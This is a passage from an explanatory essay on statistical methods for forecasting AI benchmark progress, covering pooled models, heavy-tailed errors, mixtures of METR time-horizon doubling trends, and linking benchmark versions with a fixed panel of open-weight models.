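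*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with novices, compared models that treated its five tasks separately with models that pooled them, some with an extra term for each participant's skill. Using cross-validation, the researchers chose the pooled model with the skill term. They had enough data to make this comparison because the trial included 153 people, but a forecaster with eight benchmarks would have trouble telling which kind of model predicts better.

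Pooling assumes that the new benchmark resembles a random draw from the old ones, and there are good reasons to doubt this. People design new benchmarks to be hard for current models. They also lose interest in benchmarks where scores don't improve, so the ones with long records may be those where progress was quick.

It's also easy to leave out $\gamma_t$. A model without it treats 40 benchmarks over three years as 40 separate histories and produces a narrow interval. Including it helps, but three years provide only three values for estimating $\omega$, however many benchmarks are pooled.

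A simpler fix is to assume that forecast errors have wider tails. The 2022 forecast for MATH missed by 1.9 on the logit scale, more than three times the typical miss in the 2025 survey. If errors were normally distributed with that typical size, a miss this large would happen about once in 800 forecasts. Under a *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same scale, it would happen about once in 31.

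The forecaster has to choose the four largely by judgment. A forecaster with ten past cases has about a two-in-three chance of never having seen a one-in-25 event, so a record without one doesn't show that the tails are thin. But if large misses are really as rare as the normal distribution implies, wide tails will make the forecaster underconfident every year.

To handle changes of trend, a forecaster can average over several windows of past data instead of picking one. Give equal weight to the 207-day and four-month doubling times, with a scatter of 0.3 around each:

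| Trend used | 90% interval for a 16-hour horizon after one year |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 207 days | 33 to 89 hours |
| Doubles every four months | 78 to 210 hours |
| Equal mixture of the two | 37 to 188 hours |

The mixture's interval is wider than the other two on a log scale, as it should be when nobody knows which trend will hold. It still depends on next year resembling some part of the past. If growth stopped, or its rate doubled again, the result would probably fall outside all three intervals.

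Some evidence supports favouring recent data. In the monthly tests by Thomas and colleagues, every method that modelled how scores had changed over time, including linear extrapolation and smoothing that gives recent results more weight, beat repeating the latest score. Because the models in those tests stayed the same, the results can't show how short a window of past data to use for the frontier.

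The last remedy is to collect better data by running a fixed set of models on both versions when an organisation replaces a benchmark. Costa calculates that the six or seven models in his comparisons could reveal a slope different from 1 only if the difference was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take 23 models for the two MMLU tests and 31 for METR's two suites, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same.

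Choosing models with more widely spread old scores can reduce those numbers a lot. The standard error of a slope is proportional to $1/(\sqrt{n} \times \text{spread})$, where the spread is the standard deviation of the old scores. Doubling the spread reduces the error as much as quadrupling the number of models, so about eight models with twice the spread could replace the 31. They should include some old, weak models, but METR tends to skip models far behind the frontier when it changes suites.

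This kind of link is valid only if the relationship between the two versions is the same for future models as for the ones in the set. It also requires running the old models, and companies withdraw closed ones. Costa recommends repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them. METR hadn't published a horizon for any of the 35 open-weight models in his sample.
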